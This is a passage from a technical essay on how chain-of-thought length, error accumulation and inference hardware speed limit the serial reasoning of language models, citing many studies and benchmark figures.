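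Li and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers on tasks that probably require serial work, such as combining a long series of shuffles of five objects. They trained one group of models to write the intermediate arrangements and read them back. Because intermediate results also give a model more to learn from, they trained a second group to predict the same arrangements without being able to read them back. On the shuffles, the second group mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, no better than guessing among five objects, while models with a chain of thought did well even with very few layers. Reusing the intermediate results therefore helps beyond the extra information they provide in training.

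Running a network many times does not guarantee this benefit. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, prove that diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many rounds, stay within TC0 no matter how many rounds they run, as long as the network used in each round is in TC0.

### Seventeen bits per token

Each token carries very little information back to the first layer. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most log₂ 150,000, or about 17.2 bits, while a residual-stream vector holds about 65,000 bits, roughly 3,800 times as many. Most tokens convey far less than the maximum because text is predictable. At about one bit per character and four characters per token, ordinary English conveys about four bits per token.

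This comparison overstates the loss for two reasons. A vector's raw size is much greater than the amount of useful information in it. The rough estimate for the contents of J-space was 330 bits, only about 19 times what a token can carry. More importantly, the earlier vectors don't disappear when the model writes a token. In Merrill and Sabharwal's definition of a transformer, an attention head at layer ℓ and position *i* computes

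*a*(ℓ, *i*) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ · *v*(*h*(ℓ − 1, *j*))

Here *h*(ℓ − 1, *j*) is the vector the layer below produced at position *j*, *v* extracts part of it, and the weights *w* set how much each position contributes. The sum covers earlier positions, so later passes can access everything earlier passes computed, at full width.

However, the formula connects each layer only to the one below it. If an earlier pass computed "Beth" at layer 20, a later pass can read that vector at layer 21 but not at layer 8. In a 32-layer model, any chain of more than 32 dependent layers must therefore pass through a token.

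The limited bandwidth of text does little harm when the intermediate result is compact, such as a name or a running total, but a larger result takes extra passes to write out. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, all 1,000 cells of a row can update at once, but writing the new row takes at least 59 tokens at 17.2 bits each. The model then spends most of its serial steps writing out results it could have computed in parallel.

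Li and colleagues proved a related theorem about vector width. With a fixed limit on steps, such as *n*², a model whose vectors widen in proportion to some power of *n* can solve problems that a model with much narrower vectors cannot. But if the limit can be any polynomial in *n*, the narrower model can solve the same problems by taking more steps. So in principle, a narrow channel doesn't necessarily prevent a model from solving a problem in P, though it can make the solution far slower.

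### One long chain or many short ones

A model can spend a budget of 60,000 tokens on one long chain or on ten separate chains of 6,000 tokens each. With separate chains, it can take the most common answer or use a checker to pick a correct one. If each chain has a 30% chance of success and the checker recognises correct answers, ten chains yield a correct answer 97% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they do so only 1% of the time. Separate chains therefore work well when a short chain has a reasonable chance of success.

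*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a task on which short chains of thought almost never succeed. The model sees a shuffled list of links between numbered points and must decide which of two end points is connected to the start. If the points form two separate lines of 20 links each, following them takes up to 19 lookups. The paper proves that in a simplified model of a chain, nine lookups or fewer give exactly a 50% chance of being right. Voting among such chains doesn't help, because each vote is no better than a random guess.

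They then trained small four-layer transformers on networks with several junctions, where some routes are dead ends or detours. On networks with five stages, a model trained to write out a full search, including its wrong turns, answered perfectly. A model trained to write only the shortest path scored 0%, because it had to guess at each junction and couldn't recover from a wrong guess. The chance of guessing the whole path is 1 in 48 with three stages and 1 in 768 with five, so the number of short chains needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of stages.

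A further experiment suggests that models can learn to use longer chains. The researchers retrained a model, originally trained to write direct paths on three-stage networks, on its own correct answers. Four rounds raised its share of valid solutions from 21% to 92%. Its chains grew longer than any in its original training data because some of its correct answers included backtracking.

On competition mathematics, the results depend on how researchers lengthen the chain. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, gave five open models 3, 6 or 9 blocks of 4,096 tokens. The models used the blocks either for separate attempts or for a series in which each attempt built on the last. The series scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. Its average lead was about 18 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 19 on the 2025 exam, but only 4.5 on graduate-level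 science questions, where knowing facts matters more.

The mathematics gap probably exaggerates the advantage of one chain. Many AIME problems need more than 4,096 tokens, so the limit may have cut off separate attempts that would have succeeded with more tokens. *L1* (2025), which trains models to keep to a chosen length, partly avoids this problem and still finds that voting among separate chains is almost always worse than one longer chain with the same total number of tokens.

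Other experiments favour separate chains. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compares them with inserting a prompt to wait and think more when a model is about to stop. With 16,000 tokens on mathematics problems, separate chains were about 22% more accurate. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) finds that, on tasks with a checker, many short answers without the usual thinking phase beat long thinking. They also took a seventh of the time and used as little as a quarter of the tokens.

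*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) suggests that repeated refinement has disappointing results because models often settle on an answer and keep repeating it, so later attempts explore nothing new. Separate chains at least start afresh. The paper also argues that many earlier studies of refinement did not show that it beats separate attempts for models without special training.

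The two approaches also work together. Zhang, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 36-billion-parameter model on programming contests (*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, 2026). During training, accuracy rose by about the same number of points each time the chain's length doubled. Longer chains required much more compute, because every new token attends to all the previous ones. At an average of 100,000 tokens, one training step took four hours on 256 chips.

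The researchers therefore ran up to 16 separate attempts, each with up to 16 rounds of checking and correction. Each piece of text stays short, which avoids the heavy computation a very long chain requires, while the total number of tokens can be more than ten times what was practical in training. The full system used 7.6 million tokens per problem and beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on 456 hard problems. Its final answer was right about as often as at least one of 16 answers from the original model was. Checking mattered here because two correct programs may look quite different, so the system couldn't simply choose the most common answer.

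A single long chain of reasoning works best when later steps depend on earlier ones and a short chain would end before reaching an answer. Mirtaheri and colleagues find that once a chain is long enough to succeed fairly often, improving results by adding more chains takes less compute than lengthening the chain, especially if a checker can recognise a correct answer.

### How errors build up

A long chain also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, mistakes are independent and the model never corrects them, the longest task it can finish with probability *s* has about

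*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. For an even chance of success, a model that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests with short questions hide much of the benefit of better models.

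Their experiments show that the formula's assumption of a constant error rate is too optimistic. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Almost every model got the first step right, but the best one in this test, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% accuracy for the whole task within 15 turns.

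To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. After 100 turns with a correct history, large open models such as DeepSeek V3 still made almost no errors. As the share of errors in the history rose, the models made more new errors, and larger models were no more resistant. One explanation is that language models learn to continue a text's existing pattern, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

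Thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, resisted this effect. The Qwen3 thinking models were as accurate after 100 turns of wrong answers as after 100 correct ones. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and ordinary models also improved when the researchers deleted the history. The thinking models therefore seem to have resisted the effect by ignoring the earlier answers. That is useful, but it doesn't show that a model can recover from a mistake in the middle of its own chain of reasoning, where the next step depends on the wrong result.

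Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, answering directly | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek R1, thinking | over 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one per 10,000 steps. Majority voting among separate attempts extended the length only slightly. Circuits in TC0 can add a long list of numbers, so the theory doesn't explain why the models did so badly without written reasoning. They seem not to have learned the parallel method, and writing out their reasoning let them use a simpler one.

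### How far ahead models plan

If a model worked out the answer before it began to write, its written steps would describe reasoning that had already finished. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues tested this on 12 kinds of task, using Qwen3 32B and a smaller model they had trained specifically for these tasks. They trained a small network to predict the final answer from the model's internal vectors at each point in the written reasoning.

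In one task, the models counted through a list in writing to determine whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times. For the specially trained model, the predictions were right 49%, 51% and 51% of the time after the fourth-last, third-last and second-last digits, and 97% of the time after the last. On a task about following links around a loop, the answer also became readable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

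Knowledge questions gave a different result. The vectors often contained a hint of the answer within the first few tokens, but predictions based on it were usually less accurate than the model's answers without a chain of thought. Xu and colleagues interpret the hint as a rough association rather than a finished plan. To save work, they skipped the chain of thought when the hint was strong, which happened on 16% of common-sense questions and 12% of general-knowledge questions. Average accuracy across all the tasks fell by 0.03 points.

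The models also showed little sign of planning how long their reasoning would be. The researchers could predict the length of a chain well only when it followed from the length of the input, as in counting digits. These results don't rule out longer plans, because a trained predictor can miss information that a model stores in an unexpected form. They are still good evidence that models need the written steps on multi-step tasks. They are also compatible with Claude planning a rhyme a line ahead, since that plan covered only a few words.

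### When more thinking stops helping

Longer chains are often wrong, but this is weak evidence that extra thinking causes errors, because hard questions lead to both long chains and wrong answers. A better test is to interrupt the same chain at several points and ask for an answer each time. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) does this with six open models, which wrote 8,281 thinking tokens per question on average. Depending on the model, 41% to 74% of the thinking came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak.

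This probably overstates the harm. Accuracy measured at many points varies partly by chance, so the highest point tends to look better than it was. Nobody can choose that point in advance, and the best place to stop varied widely even between repeated attempts by the same model at the same question. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. The result is strong evidence of wasted tokens, but weaker evidence that thinking lowers accuracy by as much as 13 points.

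*The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) finds that reasoning chains fall into two groups. Among the shorter ones, models express more uncertainty as the chains get longer, as we would expect if length reflects difficulty. Among the longest, this pattern does not hold, which suggests that the model is not using the extra length to deal with a harder problem. The paper reports the same behaviour in Grok 3 mini and Qwen3 32B.

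Experiments that force a model to keep thinking give more direct evidence of harm, since the experimenters choose how long it thinks. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, accuracy could fall as the model received more prompts to continue. But these prompts push a model past the point where it was trained to stop. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) avoided the decline in two small models with a different method, which kept accuracy stable over a wide range of lengths without further training. The decline seems to come from how models use the extra passes, and a faster model that kept thinking in the same way would only reach it sooner.

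### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models break down on problems beyond a certain complexity. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Models that wrote out their reasoning did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on harder ones. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method hardly helped.

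Critics blamed the test. Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that listing every move for a tall Tower of Hanoi takes more tokens than the models could write. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could write one. Khan and colleagues argued that the models failed because they had to work in text alone and couldn't run code or use other tools.

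Sinha and colleagues argue instead that the models had the right plan but could not carry it out reliably for long enough, since they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. The arithmetic supports this for the Tower of Hanoi, where the shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model makes one error per thousand moves however many discs there are, its chance of a perfect solution falls from about 60% with nine discs to 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and under 2% with twelve.

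Solution length can't explain all the failures. In the Apple experiments, models went wrong after only a few moves on some river-crossing puzzles, whose solutions are much shorter than the Tower of Hanoi's. Those puzzles require searching for the right moves, whereas the Tower of Hanoi can be solved by following a simple rule. The drop in how much the models wrote also shows that some stopped early instead of running out of room. On balance, the paper shows that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long exact procedures and some kinds of search, but not that their reasoning was an illusion.

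Later models make it hard to argue for a fixed ceiling. A ten-disc tower takes 1,023 moves. If moving discs were as easy as the adding task, a model with GPT-5's error rate on that task would complete the tower about 90% of the time. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it. The AI systems that settled famous questions in complexity theory in autumn 2026 had to search for ideas and sustain long arguments without a fatal error.

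## Fast hardware: how quickly a large model can take serial steps

A model that reasons in writing must run its forward passes one after another, so the time each pass takes limits how much it can reason in an hour. A chip's clock ticks about once a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), while one pass through a large model takes milliseconds, or millions of ticks. Most of that time goes to moving numbers from memory to the chip and between chips.

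### The clock-speed dispute

The claim that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. They get this figure by comparing transistors with neurons, allowing a thousand switches in a row for each neural spike. According to the book's website, in the simplest version of such a machine, transistors record which neurons are firing, and fixed circuitry works out which will fire next. The website says this version is probably too crude to do the brain's work and could not learn. The thousand switches allow for the missing detail.

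AI companies instead run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which load one part of a model after another into the same circuits. Ege Erdil (2024) argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that you can tell little about how fast a model thinks from a GPU's clock speed. The table gives his times for NVIDIA's A100 GPU and converts them into ticks of its 1.41 GHz clock.

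| Operation | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading from the nearest small memory | 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Any matrix multiplication at all | 4.5 microseconds | 6,300 |
| A matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently | 100 microseconds | 141,000 |
| A forward pass with 200 such multiplications in a row | 20 milliseconds | 28 million |

Matrix multiplications, which compute many weighted sums at once, make up most of a model's work. Erdil assumes about 100 layers with two multiplications each, all run in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds per token, which allows 50 tokens a second. The GPU can work on many conversations at once, but each is still limited to 50 tokens a second.

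If each multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds instead, the same 200 take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. Erdil's figure therefore applies to a GPU that is kept busy for efficiency, and is not a physical limit. If one multiplication does the work of one round of neural firing, which lasts at least 10 milliseconds, the machine is 100 times faster than the brain at Erdil's efficient setting and about 2,200 times faster at the quickest one, both well below 10,000.

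One commenter on Erdil's post pointed out that his objection applies equally to neurons, since a single spike is no more a unit of useful thought than a clock tick is. That seems right, given that a deliberate choice takes a person at least a tenth of a second. The same commenter noted that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, far more than a programmer writes. Erdil answered that this is still not ten million times faster, and that a fair comparison has to include the quality of the thinking. Another commenter claimed that AI does every task it has mastered far faster than people do. Erdil objected that this groups together very different advantages, since a model is perhaps 20 times faster than a person at producing text, while a computer is at least ten billion times faster at multiplying numbers.

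An engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplier, so that the weights never move. The engineer estimated that a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times the silicon of one high-end GPU. If each layer took ten clock ticks, a pass through 100 layers would take under a microsecond. Erdil replied that signals need time to cross such a large machine, and that later layers still can't start until earlier ones finish. The engineer accepted that nobody would build it soon, because slower systems that share their hardware earn far more from the same silicon.

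Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what physics allows, and Erdil about what existing machines do, so both could be right. But Erdil also says that current models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He bases this on an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run a large language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. That estimate is about throughput, but only latency determines how long a chain of dependent steps takes, and a brain with that much capacity still makes its deliberate choices slowly.

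### Reading the weights from memory

A large model's weights don't fit on the processor itself, so a GPU reads them from nearby memory again on every pass. The time this takes sets a minimum:

time per pass ≥ size of the weights / memory bandwidth

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates how fast a model with 7 billion parameters can write on an A100 chip. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up 14 gigabytes. The chip reads 2,039 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights once for each token takes at least 7 milliseconds, which limits the model to at most about 145 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a twentieth of a millisecond, so the chip spends over 99% of that time waiting for memory.

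Operators fill the waiting time by serving many users together, because the chip can use each weight for every user once it has read it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the number of users at which arithmetic takes as long as reading:

*b* = *p* · *C* / (2*B*)

Here *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *C* the chip's operations per second and *B* its memory bandwidth. For the A100 the result is about 150. The chip's total output can therefore rise from 145 tokens a second to about 22,000 while each user still gets 145. Companies often accept much lower speeds per user. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives typical targets for interactive services of 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, which is 10 to 20 tokens a second. Users may therefore see speeds far below what the hardware can do.

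Larger models are proportionally slower. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a single device with the usual high-bandwidth memory can generate at most a few tens of tokens a second for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead makes the model a quarter of the size and raises the limit fourfold. An 8-billion-parameter model in this format takes up 4 gigabytes, so a current phone, which reads about 77 gigabytes a second from memory, can run it at up to 19 tokens a second.

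Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The chip then reads only those sub-networks, so a model can have far more parameters without slowing down in proportion. This weakens the trade-off between size and speed but doesn't remove it. Erdil cites figures for models that use all their weights on every token. In 2024, the fastest commercial services on NVIDIA chips ran models with 8 billion parameters at about 400 tokens a second and models with 70 billion at about 150.

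Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the number of high-precision operations NVIDIA's GPUs perform per second grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid the problem by filling very large chips with SRAM, a fast kind of memory that sits beside the processing circuits. Models soon became too large to fit in the SRAM, and both companies later had to add ordinary memory outside the chip. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, recommend stacking processors directly on top of memory to shorten the path data has to travel.

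### Waiting for other chips

Splitting the weights across several chips lets each chip read a smaller share. But each chip then holds only part of each layer's result, and the chips have to combine their parts before the next calculation can start. In Erdil's model of this process, the time per pass is

*L* · *r* · 2*t*(√*N* − 1) + *W* / (*N* · *B*)

where *L* is the number of layers, *r* the number of times the chips combine results in each layer, *t* the delay between neighbouring chips, *N* the number of chips and *W* the size of the weights. The first term is waiting and the second is reading. The table applies the formula to a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, using Erdil's values of *r* = 4 and *t* = 1 microsecond and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second per chip. The first row imagines a chip that could hold the whole model.

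| Chips | Waiting | Reading | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 35 ms | 29 |
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 8.8 ms | 106 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.2 ms | 243 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 199 |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.1 ms | 103 |

The model runs fastest on 23 chips, at about 250 tokens a second. Adding more chips makes it slower. This is worse than Amdahl's law predicts, because the serial part grows as chips are added instead of staying the same. Faster memory has a limited effect for the same reason. Eight times the memory bandwidth would raise the top speed only to about 600 tokens a second.

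The result depends heavily on the network between the chips. Erdil assumes that messages travel around a ring, so the delay grows as the ring gets bigger, and says that large systems would switch to a better layout. In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA assume a much faster network that combines results from up to 128 chips in 1.5 microseconds. Erdil's formula gives about 21 microseconds for that many chips. With the faster network and the memory common in 2025, they calculate the highest speed one user could get:

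| Model | 8 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 486 tokens/s | 2,100 tokens/s |
| Llama 3 405B | 86 tokens/s | 776 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V3 (671B) | 52 tokens/s | 661 tokens/s |

Using sixteen times as many chips makes the largest Llama model nine times faster and the smaller one only four times faster. In the 405-billion-parameter model, which has 126 layers, waiting for other chips takes up over two-fifths of each pass at 128 chips. These figures are theoretical limits that leave out software delays. Davies and colleagues estimate that faster kinds of memory could allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second, even with long texts. They think 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models, shorter texts or a way to produce several tokens in parallel.

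### Speculative decoding and the Xiaomi result

In June 2026, Xiaomi announced *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026), a fast version of its trillion-parameter model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on eight ordinary GPUs. If each pass had to read all one trillion weights at 4 bits each, or 500 gigabytes, eight GPUs that each read 10 terabytes a second would take over 6 milliseconds per pass. That would limit the model to 160 tokens a second.

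Xiaomi got past this limit in several ways. The model is a mixture of experts, so each pass reads only some of the weights. Xiaomi stored the experts, which make up most of the model, at 4-bit precision. It kept the rest at higher precision because compressing everything damaged complex reasoning. The company also used speculative decoding, which produces several tokens per pass.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose the text so far is "Ann's mother is Beth" and the small model proposes ", who was born in Peru". The large model processes all the proposed tokens at the same time, as it would a prompt, and computes its own choice of token at each position. Its choices match the proposal through "born in", but its next choice is "Lima". The system keeps the matching tokens, replaces "Peru" with "Lima"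 and discards anything after it. Counting the comma as a token, one pass has produced six tokens. The pass takes little longer than a normal one because the chip still reads the weights only once, and the extra computation fills time the chip would mostly have spent waiting.

If the large model accepts each guess with probability *a*, independently of the others, and the small model guesses *k* tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

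(1 − *a*ᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − *a*)

With an 80% acceptance rate and seven guesses, the model produces an average of about 4.2 tokens per serial pass. At 1,000 tokens a second, it would make about 240 serial passes a second. Xiaomi also changed the small model so that it fills in a whole block of guesses at once instead of one by one.

The checking rule preserves the large model's output. When the large model picks its next token at random, the rule accepts and rejects guesses so that each token keeps its original probability. Speculative decoding therefore doesn't change the quality of the reasoning. It saves the most time on predictable text, such as the routine parts of a program. When the small model fails to predict a difficult step, the system falls back towards one token per pass. Tokens per second can therefore overstate how quickly a model gets through the hard parts of a problem.

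### Current speeds and their cost

By November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had reached 848 tokens a second for a single user in a test on a rack of NVIDIA chips, according to *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (EconoTimes, 2026). The same rack had reached 596 about a month earlier, so speed rose 42% without a new generation of chips.

The strongest models have also become faster. *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 writes over 30% faster than Opus 5. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than its predecessor and has a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times faster still, at twice the price per token. Xiaomi charged three times its normal price for about ten times the speed.

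Faster service costs more per token because it usually shares each reading of the weights among fewer users. The last increase in speed can be extremely wasteful. Davies and colleagues calculate that slowing one configuration of the 70-billion-parameter model from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second lets it produce nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same power. In Erdil's model, the penalty is smaller for a service with plenty of users, where running at top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest setting.

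Ordinary English carries about four bits per token, so a model producing 1,000 tokens a second outputs around 4,000 bits a second, some 400 times Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behaviour. That is far smaller than the ten-million-fold difference in speed between transistors and neurons. The comparison also covers only the rate of output, not its quality, since a sentence from a weak model contains about as many bits as one from a strong model.

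### Text diffusion models

A model can also write quickly by working on many positions at once. A text diffusion model typically starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, adding many tokens in each. If it writes 100 tokens in ten rounds, it needs ten serial passes where an ordinary model needs 100. The best-known example, Mercury 2 from Inception Labs, was the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in July 2026, writing 939 tokens a second compared with 436 for the next fastest.

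Unlike speculative decoding, this method can change the answer, because the model chooses tokens in the same round independently. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) analyses this effect for the token that marks the end of an answer. Suppose a block of eight positions should contain only end tokens in 10% of cases, because the answer has already ended, and no end tokens in the other 90%. If the model fills all eight positions independently, each has a 10% chance of being an end token, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the model would cut off many answers too early. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this is the worst possible distortion: if the correct chance of no end token is *q*, filling at most *n* positions at a time can't reduce it below *q*ⁿ.

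A model can limit such errors by filling in fewer tokens per round, which takes more time. *Accelerating Diffusion LLMs via Adaptive Parallel Decoding* (2025) treats writing one token at a time as the upper limit on quality for Dream 7B, a diffusion model. Its method varies the number of tokens per round according to the text, and makes the model much faster with little loss of accuracy. So writing in parallel can reduce quality only slightly on ordinary tests, where many tokens hardly depend on each other.

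Liu and colleagues' diffusion theorem concerns problems that need a long chain of steps. It applies to a model that refines a fixed-size answer using a network in TC0 (the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve). Earlier work had shown that the gap between such a model's answers and the correct distribution shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*T*, where *d* measures the complexity of the answer and *T* is the number of rounds. Since *d* stays the same as the question gets longer, a fixed number of rounds is enough to get the answer right with high probability. Those rounds together still have a fixed depth, so further rounds can improve the answer but can't solve problems outside TC0.

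Liu and colleagues see signs of this in practice. In one experiment, a text model's predictions were about as good after 32 rounds as after 1,024. Such plateaus fit the theorem, but they could also arise because most text doesn't require long chains of dependent steps.

The theorem doesn't cover answers whose complexity grows with the problem, which may well include long written solutions. It also doesn't cover networks that are poorly trained or trained for a different objective. A diffusion model can also write in blocks, finishing one before starting the next, and read its earlier results back as an ordinary model does. The theorem is therefore a reason not to count rounds of refinement as reasoning steps, but it doesn't prove that Mercury 2 can't reason serially.

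### What speed buys under a deadline

A model that writes the same tokens faster gives the same answer sooner, so speed improves the answer only if the system uses the time it saves. Xiaomi claims that at 1,000 tokens a second, "speed itself begins to transmute into intelligence", because the model can try dozens of lines of reasoning, check them and correct itself in the time one used to take.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026), Carlon, Ginis and Algaba measured how accuracy depends on the number of tokens a model has time to write. They stopped Qwen3-14B, a small open model, after set numbers of reasoning tokens and took the answer it favoured at that point. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the model scored 50.4% with no reasoning. The table converts the token limits into deadlines at two assumed token speeds.

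| Deadline | At 100 tokens/s | At 400 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 60.0% | 70.8% |
| 20 seconds | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| 82 seconds | 76.6% | 76.8% |

Quadrupling the speed raises accuracy by almost 11 points under the tightest deadline and by almost nothing under the loosest, because most chains of reasoning have finished by then. This supports Xiaomi's claim for urgent tasks, but the slower machine reaches the same accuracy given more time. The questions are also fairly short. On a problem that takes millions of tokens, a one-day deadline could matter as much as a five-second deadline does here.

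The extra tokens have to contain relevant reasoning. When Carlon and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning of the same length about another question, accuracy fell by 17.8 points. In runs where the model favoured a wrong answer when they stopped it, letting it continue at length raised the share it eventually got right from 20–30% to 27–38%, depending on the test and the stopping point. The model stuck with its original wrong answer in 36–56% of cases.

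A model can make up for some lack of speed by using its time better. Telling it to reason concisely and find a usable answer early raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. This was about a third of the gain from quadrupling the speed under a five-second deadline. At 2,048 tokens, the benefit was too small to be sure of.

The researchers also tested two open models from OpenAI with low, medium and high effort settings. With a limit of 512 tokens, low and medium effort beat high effort by 3 to 19 points, mainly because they finished more often. High effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish. Faster hardware lets a model use high effort under deadlines that would otherwise force it to stop early. Generating 512 tokens takes about five seconds at 100 tokens a second and about half a second at 1,000.

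The many attempts that Xiaomi describes don't necessarily need a fast model. Twelve independent attempts can run at the same time on slower hardware, given enough chips. Serial speed matters when a later attempt depends on an earlier one, as when a model tests a program, finds an error and fixes it. Ten such rounds of 10,000 tokens each take about 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second and less than two minutes at 1,000, not counting the time to run the tests.

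How much a reasoner gains from extra time also depends on how well it searches. In the replies to Erdil's post, one commenter argued, without offering measurements, that human chess players gained more than 1990s programs when both had much longer to think. The commenter's explanation was that players studied a few promising lines deeply, while programs spent their time on a rapidly growing number of moves. Erdil pointed out that a slow program could still match a top player if only the program were given far more time. The two positions are compatible, because greater speed can make up for a worse method, though the speed needed may grow enormously as problems get harder.

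Speed could have a more lasting effect through training. Reasoning models learn by writing many long chains and receiving a reward for correct answers, and a batch of chains can't finish before its longest one does. A chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 minutes at 100 tokens a second and under two minutes at 1,000. With faster generation, a developer with a fixed number of weeks could run more rounds of training or train on longer chains, and the resulting model might reason better even without a deadline. None of the speed comparisons here tests this, because each changes only how fast a finished model runs.

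## Models redesigned to narrow or widen the internal channel

Faster chips shorten each forward pass but don't change the routes information takes inside the model. Some researchers have redesigned those routes. One group makes the parts of a network communicate through a small shared store, hoping this will improve abstraction. Another replaces the written token, which carries at most about 17 bits, with a vector, hoping the extra capacity will improve reasoning. Researchers can test a designed channel by training one network with it and one without it, a comparison that is hard to make for J-space because it emerged in Claude without anyone designing it.

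### A workspace with a few slots

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built the global workspace idea into small neural networks. When an ordinary transformer processes an image, it cuts the image into patches, and each patch's position can read from every other position. In the new design, positions communicate only through a few slots, each of which holds one vector. In every layer, the positions first compete to write:

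slot(*j*) ← Σₖ *w*(*j*, *k*) · *v*(*h*ₖ)

Here *h*ₖ is the vector at position *k*, and *v* extracts part of it. The weights *w* add up to 1 for each slot and depend on how well each position matches what the slot already contains. If the match scores for four positions are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the standard formula gives weights of 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. A stricter version lets only the few best-matching positions write to the slot. With a limit of two, the weights become 88%, 12%, 0% and 0%.

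The layer then broadcasts the slots to every position, including those that lost the competition:

*h*ₖ ← *h*ₖ + Σⱼ *s*(*k*, *j*) · *u*(slot(*j*))

Each position sets its own weights *s*, so it can take more from the slots that are useful to it. The slots also persist from layer to layer, and a gate controls how much of their old content is kept.

This design needs far fewer comparisons than ordinary pairwise attention. In one task, the network divides an image into 256 patches, so pairwise attention would make 65,536 comparisons per layer. With eight slots, the network makes 2,048 comparisons to write and 2,048 to read.

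The effect on accuracy varied by task. Networks with a workspace learned faster and scored higher at detecting equilateral triangles and answering questions about coloured shapes. A harder test required tracking an object through a video while other objects sometimes covered it. The workspace version found the object's final position 71.3% of the time and the ordinary transformer 70.8%, a gap no larger than the variation between training runs.

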